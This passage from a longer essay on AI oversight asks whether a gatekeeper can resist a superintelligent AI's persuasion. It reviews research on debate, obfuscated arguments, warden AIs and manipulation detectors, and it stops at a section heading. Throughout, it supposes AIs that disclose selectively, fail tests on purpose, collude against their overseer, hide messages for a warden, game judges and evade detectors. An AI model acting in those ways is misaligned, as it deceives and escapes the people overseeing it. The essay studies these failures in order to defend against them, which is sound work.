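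She would also lose most of the reasons for building the AI. It couldn't warn her about a fault that nobody had thought to ask about, or suggest a better design for the grid. Mathematicians read proofs to understand why a theorem is true, and they would lose that too. People would also have to think of the right theorem themselves, which is often the hard part of research.

If Ines compromises by letting the AI suggest theorems, it can steer her with true ones. Suppose it proves that under its control the grid will recover from the failure of any single line within four minutes. The statement is faithful, the model is accurate and the proof is valid. Ines may conclude that the grid copes well with storms. But storms often bring down several lines at once, and the AI knows that two failures would black out the city. This is selective disclosure again, using a theorem instead of the hospital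 anecdote.

If the AI supplies a design with its proof, the design may do things that the theorem doesn't cover, and this unchecked portion grows as the output becomes more useful. For example, a proof that a control program never overloads a line doesn't show what else the program does.

Even the strictest version leaves the AI some influence, because it can choose not to prove something. If Ines submits 20 true statements and the AI could prove them all, it can choose from more than a million combinations of statements to prove. It might prove every statement that favours the handover and pretend to be stuck on those that favour keeping the human crews. She can't treat a missing proof as a refusal unless she knows the AI could have found one. A second AI working separately on the same list might find some of the missing proofs, and she could check those on her computer without trusting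 either AI.

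## Does an opposing AI expose a manipulative argument?

A second AI could help Ines by arguing against the first, as well as by looking for missing proofs. When the first AI praises its own repair in March, the second could bring up the April storm.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question. They take turns making short statements, in which they can attack what the other has said, and a human judge then decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. During training, an AI plays many debates against a copy of itself and learns from the verdicts. When a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can only question it, as in Ines's case until now, researchers call the procedure consultancy.

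The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one. A liar has to keep a story consistent under questioning from someone just as clever, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. If that is right, telling the truth is the best way to win. But the opponent must also get the judge, who is less capable than either debater, to see the flaw.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

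Ines can also use debate to check the first AI's claim that operators could keep the hospital supplied through any ten line failures in a row. The second AI names a line that fails, the first says how the operators should respond, and they do this ten times. Ines checks that each response was possible and that the hospital still has power.

If the claim is true, the first AI can answer whatever its opponent does, and if it is false, the opponent can find a series of failures that the first AI can't answer. So when both play perfectly, the side that is right wins, and Ines has checked only 20 moves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that debates like this can settle the same large class of questions as interactive proofs.

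Debates in ordinary language can work similarly. The first AI breaks its case into smaller claims, the second disputes one of them, and the first breaks that one down further. They continue until the disputed claim is one Ines can check, such as a claim about the contents of a log entry. She doesn't check the other claims because she trusts the second AI to have picked the weakest one.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

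Real debaters don't play perfectly, and an opponent may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose a debater claims that a 1,000-digit number is prime. The opponent knows this is false, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding a divisor.

The debater splits the claim in two, saying that there is no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The opponent has to say which half of the claim is false, and can only guess. The debater, who doesn't need to know where the divisor is either, then splits that half again. There are about 10^500 candidates, so it takes about 1,660 splits to reach a single one, and the opponent will almost certainly have guessed wrong along the way. Ines tries the last candidate, finds that it doesn't divide the number, and rules for the debater who was wrong.

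Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Here, the opponent could have shown Ines the quick test. But it might doubt a thousand-step argument for the handover because of long experience with similar systems, and be unable to turn that experience into a test for her. It could then only say, "One of these steps is wrong, but I can't tell which." If Ines accepts that objection, she will also have to reject long arguments that are sound, but if she dismisses it, a false argument can win whenever its flaw is hidden well enough.

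Researchers responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low. In the prime number example, the estimator can divide its doubt between the two halves. The prover gains only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong, which it can't do because it doesn't know where the divisor is.

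According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), this lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as a dishonest opponent if certain stability assumptions hold. Roughly, small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true fails that condition. If the estimator puts each step at 99.9% instead of 100%, and the steps are independent, the whole chain's probability drops to about 37%. Ines couldn't tell 99.9% from 100% for any single step.

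An honest prover therefore needs a sturdier argument, such as several separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion. Some true claims may have no such argument, and the protocol wouldn't help an honest prover defend them.

### Debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people about little-known facts in science and technology. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or had only funded exploratory research. People chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Then they chose again.

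| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote of three judges | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

After a debate, 21% of judges switched from the false statement to the true one, and only 4% went the other way. After a consultancy, in which judges talked to one persuasive AI, about as many switched in each direction, so they were no more accurate overall. But their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than after a debate.

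Earlier experiments help explain why consultancy does badly. In some, the AI or human experts had read a story that the judge couldn't see. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that in 52% of consultancy mistakes, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. As *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) points out, a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. An opponent who has read the same story can supply what the consultant leaves out, so debate should help most against selective disclosure.

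Final accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment was low, although the improvement is encouraging. Of the 92 people who judged a debate, 53 were right at the end, which could easily happen by guessing. They had started less accurate than the consultancy group, which left them more room to improve. The nine-point difference between the groups at the end could be due to chance. If a judge is right 57.6% of the time whichever statement is true, the verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would raise Ines's probability that the handover is safe from 5% to about 7%.

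### When one debater uses rhetorical tricks

Judges in those debates faced false claims, but neither side had instructions to exploit their biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side has such instructions. They generated 68 debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Four debates were ordinary. In the other 64, one side used one of four methods: building its case around the facts it had presented first, using logical fallacies, adding professional-sounding jargon, or writing at greater length. The side using the method was telling the truth in half of these 64 debates.

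Each of 369 people read one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus if they picked the side that accused the culprit. The manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7 to 11 points, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one of them. Liu and colleagues used a manipulated debate only if it had first moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none the other way, so unscreened attempts at manipulation might have had less effect.

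The judges were poor at noticing the manipulation. Afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read an ordinary one. If half of all debates were manipulated, a debate in which a judge noticed bias would have only about a 53% chance of being manipulated. Just 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also named the method.

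Judges who correctly identified the manipulative debater were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the other judges). But they named the correct culprit about as often as the others did (52%, compared with 51%). The manipulative debater was telling the truth about half the time, so someone who distrusts it will sometimes reject a true accusation. Judges who were familiar with the manipulation method were no less likely to side with the debater using it.

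The questionnaire also asked people how much biased reasoning had affected their decision, but Liu and colleagues don't report the answers. Of 194 written explanations of verdicts on manipulated debates, 13 mentioned a bias and 19 mentioned some other flaw in the reasoning. The people who mentioned a bias sided with the manipulated debater about as often as those who mentioned neither. Those who mentioned another flaw sided with the manipulated debater less often, in 9 of 19 cases.

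Giving a concrete reason didn't protect judges from the manipulation either. In one story, a guest steals a diamond necklace, and her pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose suit has large pockets. Judges who cited physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, while those who cited opportunity were right 2 times out of 13. Yet across all the stories, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who gave an explanation. This fits older evidence that people's stated reasons often leave out what influenced them.

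### Why the two studies can both be right

Carro and colleagues asked whether reading a debate makes people's existing beliefs more accurate, while Liu and colleagues asked whether the way one side presents its case can change the verdict. A debate can correct many mistaken beliefs and still favour whichever side is better at exploiting the judge. An 8.6-point shift towards the false side in the debates about science would have cut the judges' accuracy from 57.6% to 49%, no better than guessing.

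The judges also needed different things from the debaters. In the science debates, a debater could tell judges a fact they didn't know, such as that Concorde had carried paying passengers. In the detective debates, both sides had the same clues and disagreed about what they meant. Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, so the debates don't seem to have helped them much even without manipulation, though Liu and colleagues didn't measure what judges would have thought without a debate.

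The detective experiment also gave the opponent no chance to answer the manipulation, though such replies are part of what is supposed to make debate work. To isolate the effect of each method, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's statements, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy in the new wording or translate its jargon into plain English. The experiment shows that an opponent's presence isn't enough to protect a judge, but it didn't test how well an opponent could do if it noticed the tricks and objected to them.

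Even a good objection helps only if the judge takes it in. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 38% of the mistakes in debates involved a judge missing a clear argument from the honest side.

### Juries

If one judge can be misled, Ines could ask several people to judge the same debate. If five judges each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a claim, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the claim exploits a mistake they all tend to make, such as trusting jargon, all five may get it wrong.

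This matters more in debate than in an ordinary poll because the debaters help choose the claims. A judge might be right about 99% of the claims that could come up, but a debater can look for the other 1% and steer the argument there. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest varied juries, whose members are less likely to share a weakness, and warn that a majority vote will preserve any error most jurors share.

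The 65.3% from weighted voting is some support for juries, but these juries were hypothetical. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. The voters couldn't influence one another, which may have helped. In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups before giving a final answer. Their accuracy stayed at about 62% or 63%, but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

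Weighting votes by confidence works only if the more confident judges tend to be right. In the science debates, judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident people were slightly more likely to have sided with the manipulated debater. Weighting by confidence would give extra votes to an AI that can make people confident of something false.

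### AI judges and trained debaters

People can't judge every debate an AI has during training, so developers may want weaker AIs to do it. Carro and colleagues also tested AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop could be chance, and from 72% to 48% for the small model Gemma-3-4B.

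Panels of AI judges didn't reliably do better. Increasing their size from three to seven made no significant difference. When the panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion pushed judges towards the majority view whether or not it was right, and forcing them to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven judges based on several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mixture of models.

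An opposing AI can expose a flaw in an argument and still lose the debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the AI judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. One AI proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged it. The critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five combinations of models, reducing the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and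 the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A good critic could name an input that makes the program fail, which the judge could then check. Ines could likewise ask an opposing AI for something she can check, such as the log for 9 April. A general claim that the AI handles storms badly would only give her another opinion to weigh. Letting the two AIs reply to each other had no measurable benefit in these experiments, so one specific criticism may help more than a long exchange.

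Those AIs hadn't been trained to win debates, and training can change how they argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When the researchers also trained a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and didn't fall afterwards.

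This worked only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's messages. In early tests without a limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long arguments. It wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, even when the answer was right. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce this result unless developers restrict the debaters. A limit of up to 150 words prevented it here, but also stopped the critic from fully explaining some honest objections.

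The opposing AI is rewarded for winning, so a gatekeeper can't assume that it is trying to help them. It may attack a sound argument as effectively as a manipulative one.

### Winning honestly while pursuing another aim

Even if the side telling the truth always wins, it may have chosen among several honest arguments, and its choice can serve an aim unrelated to the question.

Holland and colleagues give the example of two AIs debating whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so the AI that says so deserves to win. But it could make its case with evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Its opponent gains nothing by discussing the cause, because that wouldn't change the verdict. Readers may therefore end up blaming the maintenance crew.

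They also model this mathematically as a debate with T rounds. In each round, the debater reports a probability, and its opponent can challenge the report. The opponent can win a challenge only if the report is wrong by more than a set amount. A debater with another aim can shift every report up or down by a smaller amount, Δ, depending on what it wants to convey. If Δ is small enough, this hardly affects its chance of winning. But the information the transcript reveals about the hidden topic grows at least in proportion to Δ² × T, until there is nothing more to reveal. A shift one tenth as large can therefore convey as much information if the debate has 100 times as many rounds.

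Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a persistent drift across many rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds can reveal a shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round. This gives the judge more work and catches only a steady shift in one direction. A debater that chose its examples carefully, as in the bridge example, wouldn't necessarily leave such a simple pattern.

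The result is about how much information the transcript contains. Holland and colleagues didn't test whether that information changes what anyone believes, but it could change what Ines believes. Suppose she holds a debate every week about which equipment to replace, and the AI wins each time by honestly arguing for the right repair. Whenever it has a choice of evidence, it picks an example in which a human crew made a mistake. After a year, she may think her crews are unreliable and be much readier to hand over control, even though every verdict was correct and none of the debates were about the crews.

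### When the debaters cooperate or outclass the judge

The two AIs might also work together. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters have an incentive to collaborate if the game isn't zero-sum. A developer can make the rewards zero-sum, but the AIs could still share a goal outside the game. Suppose both are copies of the same model, and both want to copy themselves through the link in the switching computers. The one arguing against the handover could attack the other's record on blackouts and never mention the link. Ines would see a fierce debate without hearing the most important objection.

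Training could break up such an arrangement, because an AI that mentioned the link would win and be rewarded. But training can reinforce only what an AI sometimes tries, so it won't help if neither copy ever mentions the link. Ines could choose an opponent from a different developer, which would make a shared aim less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

Honest opposition may also fail if both AIs are far more capable than the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* warns that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge, or resort to bribes and threats, which work as long as the judge believes them. The opponent normally responds after the judge has already seen the message. It can then correct a misleading claim, but a correction won't help if the message has stopped the judge from listening to the opponent at all. The claim that lies are easier to refute than to defend assumes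 that no such message exists.

The evidence on how well debate works as AIs improve is mixed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that when judges couldn't see the text under discussion, making the debaters more persuasive led to more accurate verdicts. But Elasky and colleagues cite a study of four oversight methods in which the weaker side's success fell under every method as the system it oversaw became stronger. Debate did best of the four for a given gap in ability. Human judges in a study by Carro and colleagues benefited from debates between AIs that knew much more than they did, but the questions were simple factual ones.

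A large gap in ability matters less when the debate ends in something the judge can check. In the debate about ten line failures, Ines could rule correctly between two superintelligences because she only had to check 20 moves. In a dispute about the April storm, she could open the log. A debate about whether the first AI plans to copy itself may never reach anything she can check. If the second AI has seen only what the first one wrote, and an honest AI would have written the same words, the second AI has no evidence of the plan to show her.

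## Can a second AI warn the listener in time?

A second AI could act as a warden, reading Ines's conversation as it happens and sending her a private note when it suspects manipulation. If the first AI asks her to picture her father's ward with the lights out, the warden might remind her that the first AI has just said waiting has almost no downside. Unlike an opponent in a debate, a warden can stay silent when it has nothing to object to.

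### Warnings during the conversation

In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made four decisions while talking to an AI. They chose a job candidate, an investment fund and a business plan, and decided how much of their computer a coding assistant could access. The AI was honest in two tasks, and in the other two it had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. Some participants also had a warden, a second AI that could warn them but couldn't block anything. It saw the messages but not the first AI's private reasoning. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions and no special training, and the manipulator was the more capable Gemini 3 Flash.

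Manipulators got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Their success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task and by just under 40 in the tasks about file access and business plans. It fell by only 19 points in the hiring task, a drop that could be due to chance. The warden may have helped less there because choosing between candidates takes more judgement than comparing the expected payoffs of funds, as it could in the investment task.

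The warden also lowered honest advisers' success rate by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it often wrongly flagged a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. False alarms about file access did less harm, because people typically offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading a single file.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which an AI took the place of the person. The 14 situations included one where a confined AI asks its operator for internet access. In each of seven model families, the most capable model tried to manipulate the least capable one. These attempts succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, and 10.8% with a warden as capable as the manipulator. So a warden can help even when the manipulator is much more capable than the warden. But the manipulators'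 general instructions didn't mention a warden, so they had little reason to try to get past one.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed warnings. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, about half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, an interface called DISARM labelled every reply that used a manipulative tactic. People could click on a reply to see which words were manipulative, what the tactic was and which hidden aim it served.

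Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's position. With it, they moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. But fewer than one in 20 of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40% showed no resistance.

The DISARM interface took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which set the tactic and aim of each reply before the chatbot wrote it, so DISARM didn't have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them barely more than it would have by chance. Their experiment therefore shows how much good warnings might help if somebody could build the detector.

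*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a working detector that checked each turn of a conversation for manipulative patterns. People without alerts followed the AI's manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. Immediate alerts reduced this to 53.7%, but the other types of alert, including those designed to force people to stop and think, had no reliable effect. Exploratory results suggested that people who recognise manipulation don't always resist it, as the losing gatekeepers in the AI-box games had found.

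In the experiments by Wachowiak's and Smith's teams, warnings arrived after the manipulative message but before the final decision. That would be too late if one message could stop Ines from listening to her warden. The warden could instead read each message first and hold it back until its note was ready, which would delay the conversation slightly.

### Detection or general distrust?

A warning can protect people by helping them tell manipulation from honest advice, or by making them distrust everything the AI says. Distrust would protect Ines from a bad handover, but it would also make her reject a true warning from that AI.

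Smith and colleagues can't separate these effects, because every chatbot in their experiment was manipulative. People with DISARM trusted the chatbot's intentions less and thought it less capable, which fits either explanation.

Wachowiak and colleagues also tested honest advisers, and the warden lowered their success rate by 8.6 points, much less than it lowered the manipulators'. But that drop may understate how much distrust the warden caused. Someone who stopped listening to the honest adviser could still read both candidates' profiles and pick the stronger one, which would count as a success for the adviser. Distrust does more harm when the AI is right about something the listener couldn't have worked out alone.

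The simulations allow a rough estimate. These are the success rates after Wachowiak and colleagues adjusted for differences between situations, models and the targets' simulated personalities:

| | No warden | Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adviser | 93.0% | 82.3% |
| Manipulator | 32.2% | 7.4% |

The warden cut the honest advisers' odds of success almost threefold, from about 13 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, and the manipulators' odds about sixfold. If general caution reduces everyone's odds by the same factor, it explains a roughly threefold cut for both groups. The warden's ability to tell manipulators from honest advisers then explains the further, roughly twofold cut for the manipulators.

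A warden would still be useful to Ines. If she responded as these simulated targets did, being persuaded would raise her probability that the handover is safe from 5% to about 13% without a warden, and to about 37% with one. However, the simulated targets followed their warden's advice much more closely than people did.

A better control would be a group that receives sham warnings, copied from other people's conversations about the same task and sent at the same points. Some people in this group would talk to an honest adviser and others to a manipulator. Any protection from the sham warnings would come from distrust, and any extra protection from the real ones would come from detection. The honest adviser should sometimes recommend something that people would otherwise reject, so that distrusting everything leads to worse choices.

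Two of Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations help separate the effect of a warden's explanations from the effect of being on guard. In one, the warden, the AI that warns the target, could send only a fixed notice of risk. Manipulators succeeded 23 percentage points more often than when the warden could explain its concerns. In the other, the target had no warden but was told to be sceptical and given a list of tactics to look for. This worked nearly as well as some wardens, though several wardens did better. The explanations therefore seem to matter, at least to AI targets, but much of the protection may come from being on guard.

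Studies of inoculation against misinformation face the same problem. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* adds new data to the evidence that inoculation games mostly make people more reluctant to believe anything. However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a recent meta-analysis in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false. It adds that some of the apparent rise in scepticism may come from study design.

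### What a detector can find in one exchange

If Ines has told the AI that her father is in hospital, the AI can use her worry to manipulate her. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a detector can spot this kind of manipulation from a customer's message and a chatbot's reply. In one example, an airline passenger short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, the chatbot always recommended the refund. When its operator told it to promote the voucher, the chatbot cited the passenger's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

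Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and tested whether detectors could distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that exploited something the customer had disclosed. Half of the test replies were exploitative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Detectors trained on labelled examples were right 79% of the time from the reply alone and 83% when they also saw the customer's message. General-purpose models with no such training averaged 62% at best. Wachowiak and colleagues' wardens had no special training either, so a trained warden might raise fewer false alarms.

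The trained detectors worked well on models they hadn't seen before, but less well on new kinds of vulnerability. When the researchers left one kind out of the training examples, the AUC for that kind was 0.73, compared with 0.84 for detectors trained on the same number of examples covering every kind. The models tended to use different tactics for different vulnerabilities, so a detector that has learned one tactic may miss another. For example, the models tended to reassure anxious customers but tell poorer ones that a cost was really a saving.

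They did worst at telling whether a sales push came from an operator's hidden goal or from the model itself. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal and sound neutral, the AUC fell to 0.61 for the kinds of models used in training and 0.53 for unfamiliar ones. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the AUC for unfamiliar models to 0.84, so these replies did contain clues, though a superintelligence's replies might not.

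### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose one conversation in a hundred is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 9% of honest ones. In 10,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and wrongly flag 891 of the 9,900 honest ones. Only 90 of its 981 alarms, or about 9%, would be right.

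An alarm still raises the probability of manipulation from 1% to 9%. That may justify spending an hour on the trial logs, but it isn't enough to conclude that the AI is manipulating Ines. Half of the alarms would be right only if the detector flagged fewer than 1% of honest conversations. If the detector raises no alarm, the probability of manipulation falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

The result depends heavily on how common manipulation is. If Ines thinks there is a one-in-three chance that an AI asking for control is manipulating her, the same alarm should raise her estimate to 83%. She could therefore give alarms little weight during routine work and take them very seriously when the AI asks for something irreversible. In practice, people who have seen ten false alarms for every real one may ignore them all.

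An AI could try to get Ines to ignore the alarm by setting it off in harmless conversations. It could also learn what triggers the detector and avoid it, just as it could avoid what she would notice through introspection.

### When false evidence fools the reader

A warden reads the same messages as Ines, so the messages may mislead it too. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 invent evidence for false claims based on real news articles. One copy drafted the evidence, a second checked it for contradictions with well-known facts, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Seven model configurations then rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5.

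The evidence raised the models' belief in the false claims by 93% on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rating was 1.94 without evidence, 1.72 with the first drafts and 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. Qwen-turbo, the only model the researchers tested with reasoning both on and off, gave these claims a higher rating with it on (4.05) than off (3.36). These models are well behind today's best, but the evidence came from an older model too, and a superintelligence would presumably write better evidence.

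Wan and colleagues then had another AI write a warning describing the intent behind the evidence, and placed it before the evidence. When GPT-4.1 wrote the warnings, GPT-5's rating for the subtlest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above its initial level. The rating fell only to 3.37 when GPT-5 wrote them. GPT-4.1 may have done better because it had produced the false evidence. The main experiment tested the warnings only on false claims, so it doesn't show whether they would also make the models doubt true ones.

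Ines's warden could check some invented evidence against records the AI can't alter, such as the trial logs. Without them, it would have to judge how plausible the evidence seemed, and the rewriting was designed to exploit that judgment.

### Training AIs to manipulate, in order to catch them

If a model is good at spotting manipulation that it could have produced itself, developers could prepare a detector by making each new AI manipulate people before release. *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022) proposes doing this in four steps:

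1. In a secure setting, train an AI to convince people of claims, some true and some false, that the researchers have already checked.
2. Have a second AI study the conversations and describe the manipulation techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Train simpler AIs to recognise those techniques, with people checking a random sample of their work.
4. Train the first AI against people who have these detectors to help them, and repeat until it stops finding new techniques.

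The developers would then release the detectors along with a version of the AI that had never been trained to manipulate people. To fool the detectors, that AI would have to invent a technique during ordinary use that the trained version hadn't found while trying to manipulate people.

The tests with true and false claims would also measure how often the AI can convince people of something false, which is what Ines most needs to know. Detectors could use the same data to give more precise warnings. For example, a detector might report that in similar conversations, liars used this kind of argument three times as often as honest speakers. Ines could use that figure as a likelihood ratio.

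The proposal's author says that it "won't scale to superintelligent AI". It might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective computing power than they could otherwise manage, but the author doubts that it would work for an AI with an IQ of 400. Some techniques may work only in contexts that the tests didn't cover, such as a new programming language. An AI that knew what the tests were for could deliberately do badly on them. Detectors that look for techniques in the text would miss an AI that tried to undermine a group merely by saying nothing good about it. And if the techniques leaked before the defences were ready, other people or AIs could use them.

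The author still thinks the work could be worthwhile, because slightly more capable AIs that people can supervise might help find a better method.

### Techniques that nobody recognises

A superintelligence might use a technique that no human or weaker AI can recognise. The four steps require people to understand the techniques, but not to discover them. Someone might never notice that a speaker had used "important" in two slightly different senses, but could confirm it once a detector pointed it out. For techniques that people can't understand even when they are pointed out, developers could train detectors to find the patterns anyway, but people then couldn't check whether the detectors still worked in new situations.

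If the AI kept convincing people of false claims in tests and no analyst could explain how, that would still be a useful warning. Ines would know not to treat being convinced by this AI as evidence that a claim is true. Success in the tests is hard to fake, but the AI could fail on purpose, so the tests are better at showing that an AI is dangerous than that it is safe.

A warden can also object to a request without recognising any manipulation technique. In the file-access task, one of the warden's correct warnings pointed out that a website project didn't need access to all of the user's personal files. However skilfully the AI had argued, Ines's warden could still ask why it needs the switches tonight, or why the switching computers have a link to the outside world. This may be a better use of a warden than looking for manipulative language, which barely predicted how far people's beliefs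 moved in Shen and colleagues' tests. Questioning the request wouldn't help if it looked reasonable and the danger lay in something only the AI knew.

### Trusting the warden

The warden is another AI that talks privately to Ines, and she has to trust it. It could persuade her to reject honest advice, or it could stay silent when the advice was dangerous. People in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, even though it sometimes warned them against honest advisers. A trusted warden may also make people more willing to keep talking to a dangerous AI, a risk Smith and colleagues call a "protective honeypot".

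Ines could choose a warden that is less capable than the speaker and comes from a different developer. A less capable AI is probably less able to carry out a plan of its own, and her engineers could test it on recorded conversations in which they know the speaker's instructions. The simulations suggest she might lose little protection this way, at least against current models. The proposal to train manipulative AIs recommends narrow detectors that don't plan far ahead, because these would be less able to collude with the AI they watch.

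But a less capable warden is easier to fool, and the speaker can influence the warden because it reads everything the speaker writes. A superintelligence could address one argument to Ines and hide another for her warden in the same message. A warden that also reads the speaker's activations might help because it doesn't depend only on the words, though the speaker might learn to control its activations too.

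Ines could also limit the warden to a short list of fixed warnings. It would then have little chance to manipulate her, no matter who was influencing it. But manipulators in the simulations did much better against wardens limited to a fixed notice. A warden that is free to explain more can give Ines more help, though it could also do more to mislead her.

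## What tests and rules could a gatekeeper fix in advance?

A warden has to judge each message as it arrives, but Ines can settle other things before the conversation starts: how sure she must be before she signs, which tests the AI has to pass, and who else has to agree. Economists call this precommitment. It works best if the AI can't reopen these decisions, so she could leave the rules with a colleague who never talks to the AI, as with the note of her first estimate. If she has already worked with the AI for a year, that colleague should also write the rules.

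The rules need to limit how many times an AI can take a test. An unsafe AI with a one-in-ten chance of passing on each try has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

### The release threshold

Suppose that wrongly giving the AI control would cost 1,000 times as much as rightly giving it control would gain. If p is the probability that the handover is safe, signing is worthwhile on average only if

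p × 1 > (1 − p) × 1,000

So p has to be above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Being 99% sure isn't enough, because in 1,000 such cases Ines's 990 gains would total 990, while her ten losses would total 10,000.

The gatekeeper needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to move from even odds to 99.9% confidence that an AI is safe. From her actual starting point of 5%, she needs a ratio of 19,000. A test can supply a ratio of 1,000 only if safe AIs pass it at least 1,000 times as often as unsafe ones. Three tests with a ratio of 10 each would together give the same ratio, but only if passing one didn't make an unsafe AI more likely to pass the others. It probably would, because a superintelligence that can cheat on one test can probably cheat on several.

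Being convinced by a current AI is not nearly enough evidence that it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. People answered, then discussed some of the questions with an advisor who had been told which answer to defend. In the last conversation of one experiment, the advisor always disagreed with the person's first answer. GPT-5 convinced people 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which would raise Ines's confidence that the AI is right from 50% to 55%. Human advisors convinced people 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong, so being convinced by one of them was better evidence.

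### Testing the AI and its argument

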